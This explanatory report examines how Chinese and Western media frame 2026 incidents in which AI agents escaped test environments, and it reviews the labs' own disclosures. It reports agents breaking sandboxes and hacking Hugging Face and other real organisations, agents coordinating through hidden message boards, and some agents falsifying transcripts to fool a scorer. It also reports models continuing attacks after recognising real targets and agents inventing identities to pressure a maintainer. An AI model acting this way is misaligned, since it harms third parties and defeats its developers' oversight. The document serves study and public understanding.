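# How Chinese and Western media frame incidents of AI loss of control

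## What loss of control means and how news frames an event

In AI safety research, loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts outside the effective control of the people responsible for it. For years the phrase was used mostly by researchers, but it became news in 2026, when AI agents built by American and Chinese companies left their test environments or acted against their instructions, and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems. Chinese-language and English-language coverage could give readers rather different ideas of what had happened, who was at fault and what governments should do. These differences have some practical importance because the American and Chinese governments have announced a channel for warning each other about such incidents.

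An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps of a task on its own. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. An escape happens when an agent reaches systems or networks outside its sandbox. The agent may have broken a barrier, or somebody may have set the barrier up wrongly. Both happened in 2026, and the word "escape" covers both, although they suggest quite different things about the agent.

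Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the definitions of "loss of control" in use and found no agreement among them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, written by scientists from many countries, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That case arguably counts under the European wording, because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but not under the report's definition, because regaining control was easy. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 is broad enough to cover a system that merely behaves contrary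 to its instructions, while experts who met in Shanghai the same year kept the term for systems posing catastrophic and existential risks. A journalist who writes that an agent got out of control and a company spokesman who denies it may therefore both be using reasonable definitions.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely define control itself, which may be part of the trouble. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so control is a matter of degree and depends on who holds it. If a laboratory's agent escapes a test for an afternoon and enters someone else's server, the laboratory has lost control of the test but kept control of nearly everything else. The server's owner would describe the event differently, because the agent entered a system that the owner is meant to control.

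### Two scales of severity

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

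To put numbers on this, the researchers went through 130 publications, found 40 scenarios of lost control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale represents about $550 trillion. A score of 62, or $1.4 billion, separates a deviation from bounded loss of control. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 American risk assessment used to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss of $1 million scores 41.

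*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) calls the boundaries between its degrees of loss of control inexact, and there are two further reasons for caution. It uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the second criterion adds little to the scores. The least expensive of its 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so the lowest band has no example from the literature. An agent that breaks into one company's servers and is back under control within days would normally belong in that band. The distinction is still useful for reading the news. The paper's summary warns that confusing the degrees invites overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

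The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, based its scale on a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing a goal while appearing obedient), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The level depends on where these indicators appear and in what combination.

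| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
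| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI system successfully pursuing its own goals, with cascading effects |

Apollo's scale measures the damage from one event, while the scale from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) measures how far a behaviour has spread across many. A harmless escape can therefore rank lowest on Apollo's scale and still raise the level on IST's. Applying IST's scale also takes judgement. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates that summer's incidents at Level 2, although it finds three indicators together in one of them, and two in the same system already meet a criterion for Level 3.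 The report also criticises commentary up to then as either very alarmist or too quick to play the matter down.

### How a frame works

Media scholars study such choices as framing. Most start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), in which to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular reading of it. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the cold war presented foreign civil wars as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and proposed American support for the other side as the remedy.

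News can frame an event without stating anything false. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as the certain death of 400 people, 22 percent chose it.

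An invented escape shows how this works in a news story. Here is one report.

> An AI agent broke out of its test environment on Tuesday and copied files from a university's server. It ran for nine hours before an engineer at Corvane, its developer, stopped it. Nobody had told the agent to leave. It got out through a software flaw while working on a security puzzle. A member of parliament wants outside inspectors at such tests. Corvane has repaired the flaw, which its engineers had known about for two weeks.

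And here is another.

> Corvane's engineers knew about a software flaw in their test environment for two weeks before repairing it. On Tuesday an AI agent working on a security puzzle got out through the flaw and copied files from a university's server. Nobody had told it to leave. An engineer stopped the agent after nine hours. A member of parliament wants outside inspectors at such tests.

The two reports contain the same facts, and either could run in Beijing or New York. In the first, the problem is a machine acting on its own, and the cause is the agent's initiative. Most of the judgement is in the words "broke out", and outside inspection comes before the repair. In the second, the problem is poor maintenance, the cause is a delay by named people, who are blamed for it, and the repair looks like most of the answer. Both describe a deviation on Apollo's scale. An editor could sharpen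 either report by cutting one sentence, such as the mention of two weeks in the first or nine hours in the second. Entman holds that such omissions may matter as much as what stays in. He also warns that a frame in the text won't necessarily affect readers, who bring their own ideas.

### Who speaks in each system

The party's and the government's own outlets are at the centre of the Chinese media system. State Media Monitor's *China* covers 17 active organisations, including *People's Daily*, *China Daily*, the news agency Xinhua and China Media Group, which includes the broadcaster CCTV. None has an independent governing board. Ministries also have newspapers, and the most important for AI is the science ministry's *Science and Technology Daily*. More commercial licensed outlets, such as the magazine *Caixin*, are further from the state, as is the large technology press that publishes through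 the messaging app WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* likens 36Kr, one of these technology outlets, to the American site TechCrunch.

Many of the smaller titles are "self-media", accounts run by people without official press credentials. Fang (2024) writes in *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead* that a licensed newsroom gives its reporters some protection but also limits them, while teams without a licence for original reporting tend to avoid hard news and openly political topics. Company founders also address the public directly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, comments on AI to millions of followers, and his company sells protection against some of the dangers he discusses. Much of this material ends up on Weibo, a microblogging site with a closely watched list of trending topics.

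In English-language coverage, wire services such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports to other outlets, so one reporter's opening sentence may appear in hundreds of places within the hour. National newspapers add interviews and investigations. Technology outlets such as *Wired* and TechCrunch write for readers who know terms like "sandbox", and newsletters such as *Transformer* serve people who work on AI or AI policy. Executives and laboratories publish on their own sites and on X, often giving the first public account of an incident.

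### What shapes the selection

The most obvious difference is that the party directs the media in China. The Tibet Post's *PRC is the world's largest prison for journalists* quotes Reporters Without Borders as saying that the party's Propaganda Department sends all media a detailed daily notice with guidelines and censored topics. Censors also delete what has already been published, and The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* describes posts about self-driving crashes that drew wide attention online before they were removed.

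Instructions are probably only part of the explanation, though. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists in 2024, and several described a duty they seemed to accept. One, at a municipal newspaper, told her, "The news media doesn't tell lies; rather, it selectively tells the truth." Another, from the online arm of a national outlet, said that some experts at forums call AI no threat yet while others call safety urgent, and that the newsroom may choose not to show all the views when it is hard to verify who is right. This is directly relevant to loss of control, because experts disagree about it. Kuai's sample comes mostly from public outlets, with only one journalist from a private technology title, and her interviews took place before the incidents of 2026.

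Chinese journalism on AI can still be critical. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* examined 23 influential investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found them generally sceptical, sometimes hostile. The investigations covered dating apps, delivery riders and factory surveillance. American and European reporters paid more attention to regulators and lawsuits, which Chinese outlets seldom followed closely before an official decision.

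The press can narrow a debate even without a propaganda department. Entman points to American news before the 1991 Gulf War, which offered two remedies, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait got little coverage because no powerful politician was arguing for it. He adds that reporters who follow the rules of objectivity often let the most skilful sources impose their frame. In an AI incident, the most skilful source may well be the company that built the agent.

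Commercial nationalism, the use of national feeling to win sales or viewers, pushes coverage in another direction. *The Commercialization of Cyber Nationalism in China* (Wang and Li, 2024) describes self-media accounts and platforms that earn money from hostility to foreigners, which the state tolerates and sometimes tacitly approves. That tolerance has limits, and several platforms announced curbs after attacks on Japanese children in 2024. Older media used the same approach earlier. In The Dish's *China's Fox News* (2011), the media analyst Jeremy Goldkorn explains how *Global Times* took a jingoistic tone when newspapers had to earn more of their own money. Wang and Li's evidence concerns Japan, but it seems reasonable to infer that a story about an American laboratory's runaway agent would suit the same market. They also note that commercial nationalism has parallels in other countries,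 and an English-language story about a dangerous Chinese model can sell in much the same way.

Chinese and Western news organisations both pursue readers, but Fang explains that Chinese platforms largely limit news organisations to advertising income, while subscriptions have worked elsewhere. *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (2022) summarises research indicating that Weibo's editors help choose the trending topics, partly to raise engagement. Official accounts also compete for attention. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up* counts 18,684 of them on the video app Douyin, which has trained their operators to build an audience. A story about an AI system escaping human control is attractive whether the aim is advertising income, subscriptions or engagement. A Chinese editor may want to run such a story but also know that the party prefers good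 news about AI, and the decision could depend on whether the system is Chinese or foreign.

### The limits of "Chinese" and "Western"

The labels "Chinese" and "Western" are convenient but imprecise. *China Daily*, Xinhua and *Global Times* all publish in English, as does *Sixth Tone*. *Sixth Tone* belongs to a Shanghai media group under the city's party committee, yet it published the study of critical journalism described above. Fang describes Chinese-language writers who publish uncensored work abroad through newsletters and Instagram. Newspapers in Singapore and elsewhere in Asia reprint Reuters and Bloomberg, so a journalist in San Francisco may have written an "Asian" report of an escape.

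Outlets within each group also vary widely. In 2024 *The Beijing News*, which is under the city's propaganda department, revealed that tankers were carrying cooking oil right after industrial oil, and a video-maker working alone then used public data to trace one of the trucks. A Reuters bulletin and a newsletter for AI researchers differ about as much as those two sources do. A story's framing usually depends more on who owns the outlet, who the intended readers are and where the text came from than on the language it is written in.

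## What the American labs disclosed in 2026

Much of what the public knows about escaped agents in 2026 comes from the organisations that were running them. Outsiders couldn't see the test environments or the logs, so these organisations chose which facts to release first and how to describe them. Two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), wrote most of the important documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests both companies' models, wrote another.

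### An escape on request

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. An entry labeled "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape" describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to get out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but public.

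The model was instructed to break the barrier, so the escape is mainly evidence of its capability. A news story that leaves out the instruction gives a quite different idea of the event. Nobody asked for the posts, which Anthropic called "concerning", so they are evidence of what the model would do unprompted. The model also didn't fully escape containment. According to a footnote, it showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems.

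Anthropic generally calls such behaviour "reckless", a term it uses loosely for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits. The company says the term generally implies nothing about the model's reasoning. The system card mentions a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let its staff use them. It gives no date for the sandbox test, so outsiders cannot tell how long the disclosure took.

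### From unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced a break-in that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (keys and passwords). The company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face analysed with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial services refused the work. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and didn't know which model the attacker had used.

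For five days, the public story was about a crime. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker", an "adversary" and a "campaign", which was reasonable given what its staff could see. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. This was an escape in the strong sense, because the agents got through a barrier that OpenAI believed was closed.

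OpenAI described the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and the models as "hyperfocused" on their goal. With this wording, the company admitted a failure while advertising its product. It also encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models, and announced in the statement's headline that OpenAI and Hugging Face would "partner to address" the incident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was plainer. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, dropped the language of crime and said publicly that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record reported.

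OpenAI quickly came under pressure to release more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July. The next day a spokesperson called the event "an important moment for AI safety" and promised a technical report. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for an investigation, and several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

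On 28 July the technology chief of Modal, a cloud computing company, said that OpenAI's agents had also hacked one of Modal's customers. The same day OpenAI updated its statement to say that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model.

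The update also changed the description of the main model. On 21 July OpenAI had called it a "pre-release model", which suggests that customers would soon be using it. The update instead described it as an "internal-only research prototype" that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement did not cover other incidents. The technical report that followed in August described a separate internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, that had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different training in its later stages.

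### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation both came out on 26 August, and both also appeared in Chinese. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. The technical report started its account in May, when OpenAI was still training the models, whereas the July statement had started with the escape.

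| Date (2026) | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Others later find such notes and answer them |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages during a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
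| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the package store. OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation. Agents gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters |
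| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

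In July OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but the team discovered it six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The evidence supports the blunter version. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know of the message board or grasp its significance. But one of its teams had seen an agent using such a board in May, and responders had found one again on 27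 June.

By August OpenAI's vocabulary had moved from computer security towards AI safety. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company "and for the world", and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. In Entman's terms, this widens both the problem and the remedy, because it treats one company's failure as an early case of something that the whole industry, or the whole world, has to deal with. There is good reason to think so, but this frame also suits OpenAI because the failure was its own.

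### What the outside investigators counted

The independent investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking exercises, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's internal research model powered roughly 95 percent of the agents involved, and its public model GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

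The most alarming finding was that at least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, the records of what each agent did. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50 percent. About 7 percent falsified something, and every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. A reporter could therefore write "half", "a fifth" or "one in fourteen" and have a source for each. The investigators chose their sample of about 1,300 transcripts because the agents had used the message board or showed signs of involvement in the intrusion, so none of the percentages applies to the tens of thousands of agents in the whole test.

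In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents were always trying to fool the automatic scorer that graded the exercises, never a human. They had concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

METR and OpenAI differ slightly on the motive for the break-in. OpenAI wrote in July that the models wanted "test solutions", and in August it still called looking up solutions a main driver. METR's investigators think the agents mostly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their own exercise was impossible. OpenAI's figures fit this reading quite well. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises that came up on the message board were among those 198. "Cheating on a test" is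 a fair summary of what the agents did, but "stealing the answers" is probably less accurate.

The investigation was independent, but within limits that OpenAI set. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company's offices. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

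The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages seem reliable because they come fairly directly from logs. The percentages for interest in tampering deserve less confidence because they depend on an AI model's reading of long and confusing transcripts.

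### Claude in three real organisations

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months or more. Anthropic found all three cases within two days of starting to look, and wrote to the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything.

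Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the connection was open and Claude could get online without breaking through a barrier. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Its task was to break into a fictional target, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

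The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

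Anthropic blames what went wrong mostly on "a harness and operational failure" and less on the models' alignment. The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. This framing is similar to the second version of the invented Corvane story, where poor maintenance explains the escape. Anthropic's description is right about the way in, but it explains less well what happened afterwards. A wrong setting doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company. Mythos 5 at one point reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behaviour.

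The report also compares Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's. Anthropic praises OpenAI for publishing, then lists three differences: Anthropic's review was "proactive", its models used an open path while OpenAI's had exploited a new flaw, and its newest model stopped. Each point is accurate, but the review came only after OpenAI had shown that one was necessary. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about newer models from three isolated cases, but it gives the newest model's behaviour as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism".

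### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its incident more quickly. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on the 28th, and the institute published an account on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had made 122 attempts at hacking exercises with several models. In 10 of them, according to the statement Cyber Daily quotes, an agent did something on the live internet that nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 unapproved actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

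In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the volunteer in charge, who saw through the attempt and refused. In its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the institute wrote that the agents' attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and had disabled some safety filters. It hadn't told them what they must not do online, a detail in the technical paper that the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights. The word "escape" doesn't fit this incident, because there was no barrier for the agents to get past. Yet without being asked to, they engaged in some of the most deliberate-looking deception of the summer.

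| Event | Who disclosed it | Time from event to disclosure | The barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox | Anthropic | Unknown | Broken, on instruction |
| OpenAI agents first reach the internet, 26 May | OpenAI | Up to three months | Broken |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 days | Broken |
| Claude enters three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Three months or more for the earliest | Open by mistake |
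| Agents in British tests target real people, from 25 July | AISI | 10 days | None; access was deliberate |

### Is Level 2 the right grade?

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed three of these events (the Hugging Face break-in, the Claude incidents and the British tests) at Level 2 of its six-level scale. It did so because the agents' behaviour had moved from a test environment into real systems, and because all three events showed the same indicator, acquiring resources without permission.

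The three events qualify for Level 2 even though they all began as tests, with no customer using the agents. Incidents in real use are one route to Level 2, but several research findings on the same indicator are also enough.

A higher grade, Level 3, looks like the better fit. The two indicators that IST found in the OpenAI models, taking resources without permission and competently pursuing the wrong goal, are already enough for Level 3. Three cases with a shared indicator within a few months also look like the consistent pattern that Level 3 describes. The reports of 26 August, which IST couldn't yet read, add evidence of growing sophistication, from a single note in May to a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents in July.

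It is more doubtful that any case reached Level 4. The OpenAI agents got around safety controls on their own, which comes close to meeting one of its criteria, but no case clearly meets the others. The British case had three indicators but no known harm. The Hugging Face case involved harm, but the concealment that METR's investigators found was experimental and aimed at an automatic scorer.

IST's summary lists scheming, perhaps the most frightening of its seven indicators, among the behaviours it saw, but none of its three case studies identifies any. IST also gives the British total as 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, while the British institute counted 19, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The miscount doesn't affect the grade. IST's list of conditions common to all three events is more useful: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a way onto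 the internet.

### Gaps in the record

Media coverage tends to fill gaps in the labs' disclosures. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends distinguishing between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. The record is fullest on what the models did. OpenAI has published much less about why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and in August it was still reviewing how it handles warnings. It also withheld some of the context about how it had trained the main model, which readers would need to judge whether the behaviour was a fluke or predictable. METR's investigators did not examine that question, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

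The list of victims is incomplete too. OpenAI refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". Anthropic named none of the three organisations affected in its case, one of which it still hadn't managed to reach by 30 July. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement, so a journalist could present the incident as a possible crime or as an accident between partners.

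No one knows how many similar incidents have stayed private, either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 earlier cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, and METR could not rule out much more severe ones that companies had missed or not disclosed. Twenty-one of the cases came from Anthropic's system cards and three from a post by OpenAI. METR found others in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean that its models misbehave more, but it may just as well mean that the company publishes more, and a newspaper that ranks developers by their known incidents can't tell which explanation is right.

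## The Chinese and English words for an AI that escapes control

Much of what Chinese and American readers learn about each other's view of these incidents comes through translation, and a translator's choice of verb can change how much intent and guilt a sentence implies. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published an English version of an article on the Hugging Face break-in by China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The ministry wrote that OpenAI's model 失控出逃 (shīkòng chūtáo), roughly "got out of control and fled". The translation says it "went rogue and escaped", though nothing in the Chinese corresponds exactly to "rogue". Claude, an American AI model, produced the translation and Sinocism edited it, so the English line is only partly evidence of how the ministry talks.

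### Seven Chinese expressions

Chinese writers can choose from at least seven expressions for what the agents did, and they range from slang to committee language.

| Expression | Literal sense | Everyday use | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 (shīkòng) | Lose control | Cars, fires, crowds, tempers | Neutral; common in headlines and in official documents |
| 越狱 (yuèyù) | Break out of prison | Convicts; unlocking an iPhone | Informal and vivid |
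| 出逃 (chūtáo) | Run away, flee | Fugitives, zoo animals | News and storytelling |
| 逃逸 (táoyì) | Flee, slip away | Hit-and-run drivers; leaking gas | Formal: police, law, science |
| 自作主张 (zìzuò zhǔzhāng) | Make one's own decision | Children or employees who act without asking | Conversational and disapproving |
| 行为偏离预期 (xíngwéi piānlí yùqī) | Behaviour departs from expectation | Rare in conversation | Technical |
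| 脱离人类控制 (tuōlí rénlèi kòngzhì) | Break away from human control | Rare in conversation | Formal, official |

When a Chinese speaker uses 失控 to describe a car, the car is the subject of the sentence, and the speaker needn't mention the driver. The word implies very little about intention, and a journalist can use it about an AI without mentioning the developer. English translations can change this. ChinaTalk reports that state-led accounts on Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model", which makes the company the subject and so presents it as the party at fault. ChinaTalk gives the hashtag only in English, so it is hard to know whether the Chinese original was as direct.

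失控 covers much more than escaped agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, applies it both to the behaviour of agents and to a single machine that malfunctions among warehouse robots or in a drone swarm. A count of Chinese news stories containing the word will therefore include stories about robots and runaway cars.

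出逃 and 逃逸 both mean to flee. 出逃 suggests a motive, because a person who 出逃 usually has something to get away from and often a pursuer. 逃逸 suggests guilt when police use it for a driver who leaves the scene of an accident, but it is neutral when scientists use it for gas leaking from a container. Security engineers use it about as neutrally in 沙箱逃逸 ("sandbox escape"), though a general reader may still associate it with the driver's guilt.

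The ministry used the phrase 自作主张 to describe what OpenAI's model had shown it could do. The phrase means making a decision that was someone else's to make. A manager might use it about an assistant who signed a contract without asking. It is a criticism, but it doesn't necessarily imply malice, since people who 自作主张 often mean well. Sinocism's translation, "act on its own", conveys the independence but not the criticism.

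The two technical phrases are much more neutral. 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour deviating from expectations") could describe a minor equipment fault, and it blames nobody. TC260 uses it as the heading for models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. Someone who skimmed the headings could miss that this one covers most of what alarmed people in 2026.

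脱离人类控制 describes a condition more than an event. TC260 lists it among AI's effects on society as a whole, separately from the misbehaviour of individual models. Of the seven expressions, it is the closest to what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control. The Chinese phrase does not specify whether the AI escapes human control or people give it up.

### Who broke out of prison?

越狱 is the most troublesome of the seven terms. Chinese technology users adopted it as the equivalent of "jailbreak", at first for removing Apple's restrictions from a phone and later for tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. In both uses, a person breaks the restrictions. In 2026 writers also used it for a model that leaves its sandbox, which is closer to the literal meaning, "escaping from prison", because the model itself gets out.

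Here is an invented headline:

> 新模型测试中越狱，公司紧急修复漏洞

A reader who sees the headline "New model 越狱 in testing, company rushes to fix flaw" can't tell what happened, because 越狱 ("jailbreak") can refer to a user's trick or a model's escape. A tester may have worded a request so cleverly that the model explained how to make a weapon, in which case the company has to improve the model's refusals. Or the model may have got out of its test environment and onto the internet, in which case the company has to repair the environment and find out what the model did outside. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by using 越狱攻击 ("jailbreak attack") for the trick and 突破沙箱 ("break through the sandbox") for the escape, but a short headline may not have room.

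The ministry's article opens by warning that the reader's phone or computer may be the next target of an AI that has 越狱, which Sinocism translates as "breaks out of jail". A few lines later, Sinocism translates the same word in a section heading as "Jailbreak". An English reader who started at that heading would probably imagine a user tricking a chatbot rather than an AI escaping.

The confusion is worse in this case because OpenAI's staff had removed some of the safeguards before the agents broke through the sandbox. Calling the whole episode 越狱 makes it easy to forget the staff's role.

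### The English words

The English word "rogue" meant a vagrant or swindler before people applied it to elephants that live apart from the herd. Journalists now use it for states and bank traders, usually in headlines or speech and seldom in technical writing. It suggests that something has a will of its own and has broken with its group. It can also shift blame away from whoever was in charge, as when a bank blames a "rogue trader", and a company that blames a "rogue model" may benefit in the same way.

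"Escape" has nearly the same range as 逃逸, since both gas and prisoners can escape. It suits both technical reports and headlines, and it leaves open whether the act was intentional. "Breakout" is more dramatic and implies forcing a way through a barrier. It fits OpenAI's agents, which exploited a software flaw, but not Claude's entry into three organisations or the British tests, because the agents in those cases had no barrier to break.

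"Containment" came to AI from fields such as nuclear engineering and disease control. The word implies that the thing inside is dangerous and that someone has a duty to keep it there, so "a failure of containment" puts the blame on whoever had that duty. TC260's nearest equivalent is 隔离 (gélí), "isolation", which is also the ordinary Chinese word for quarantine.

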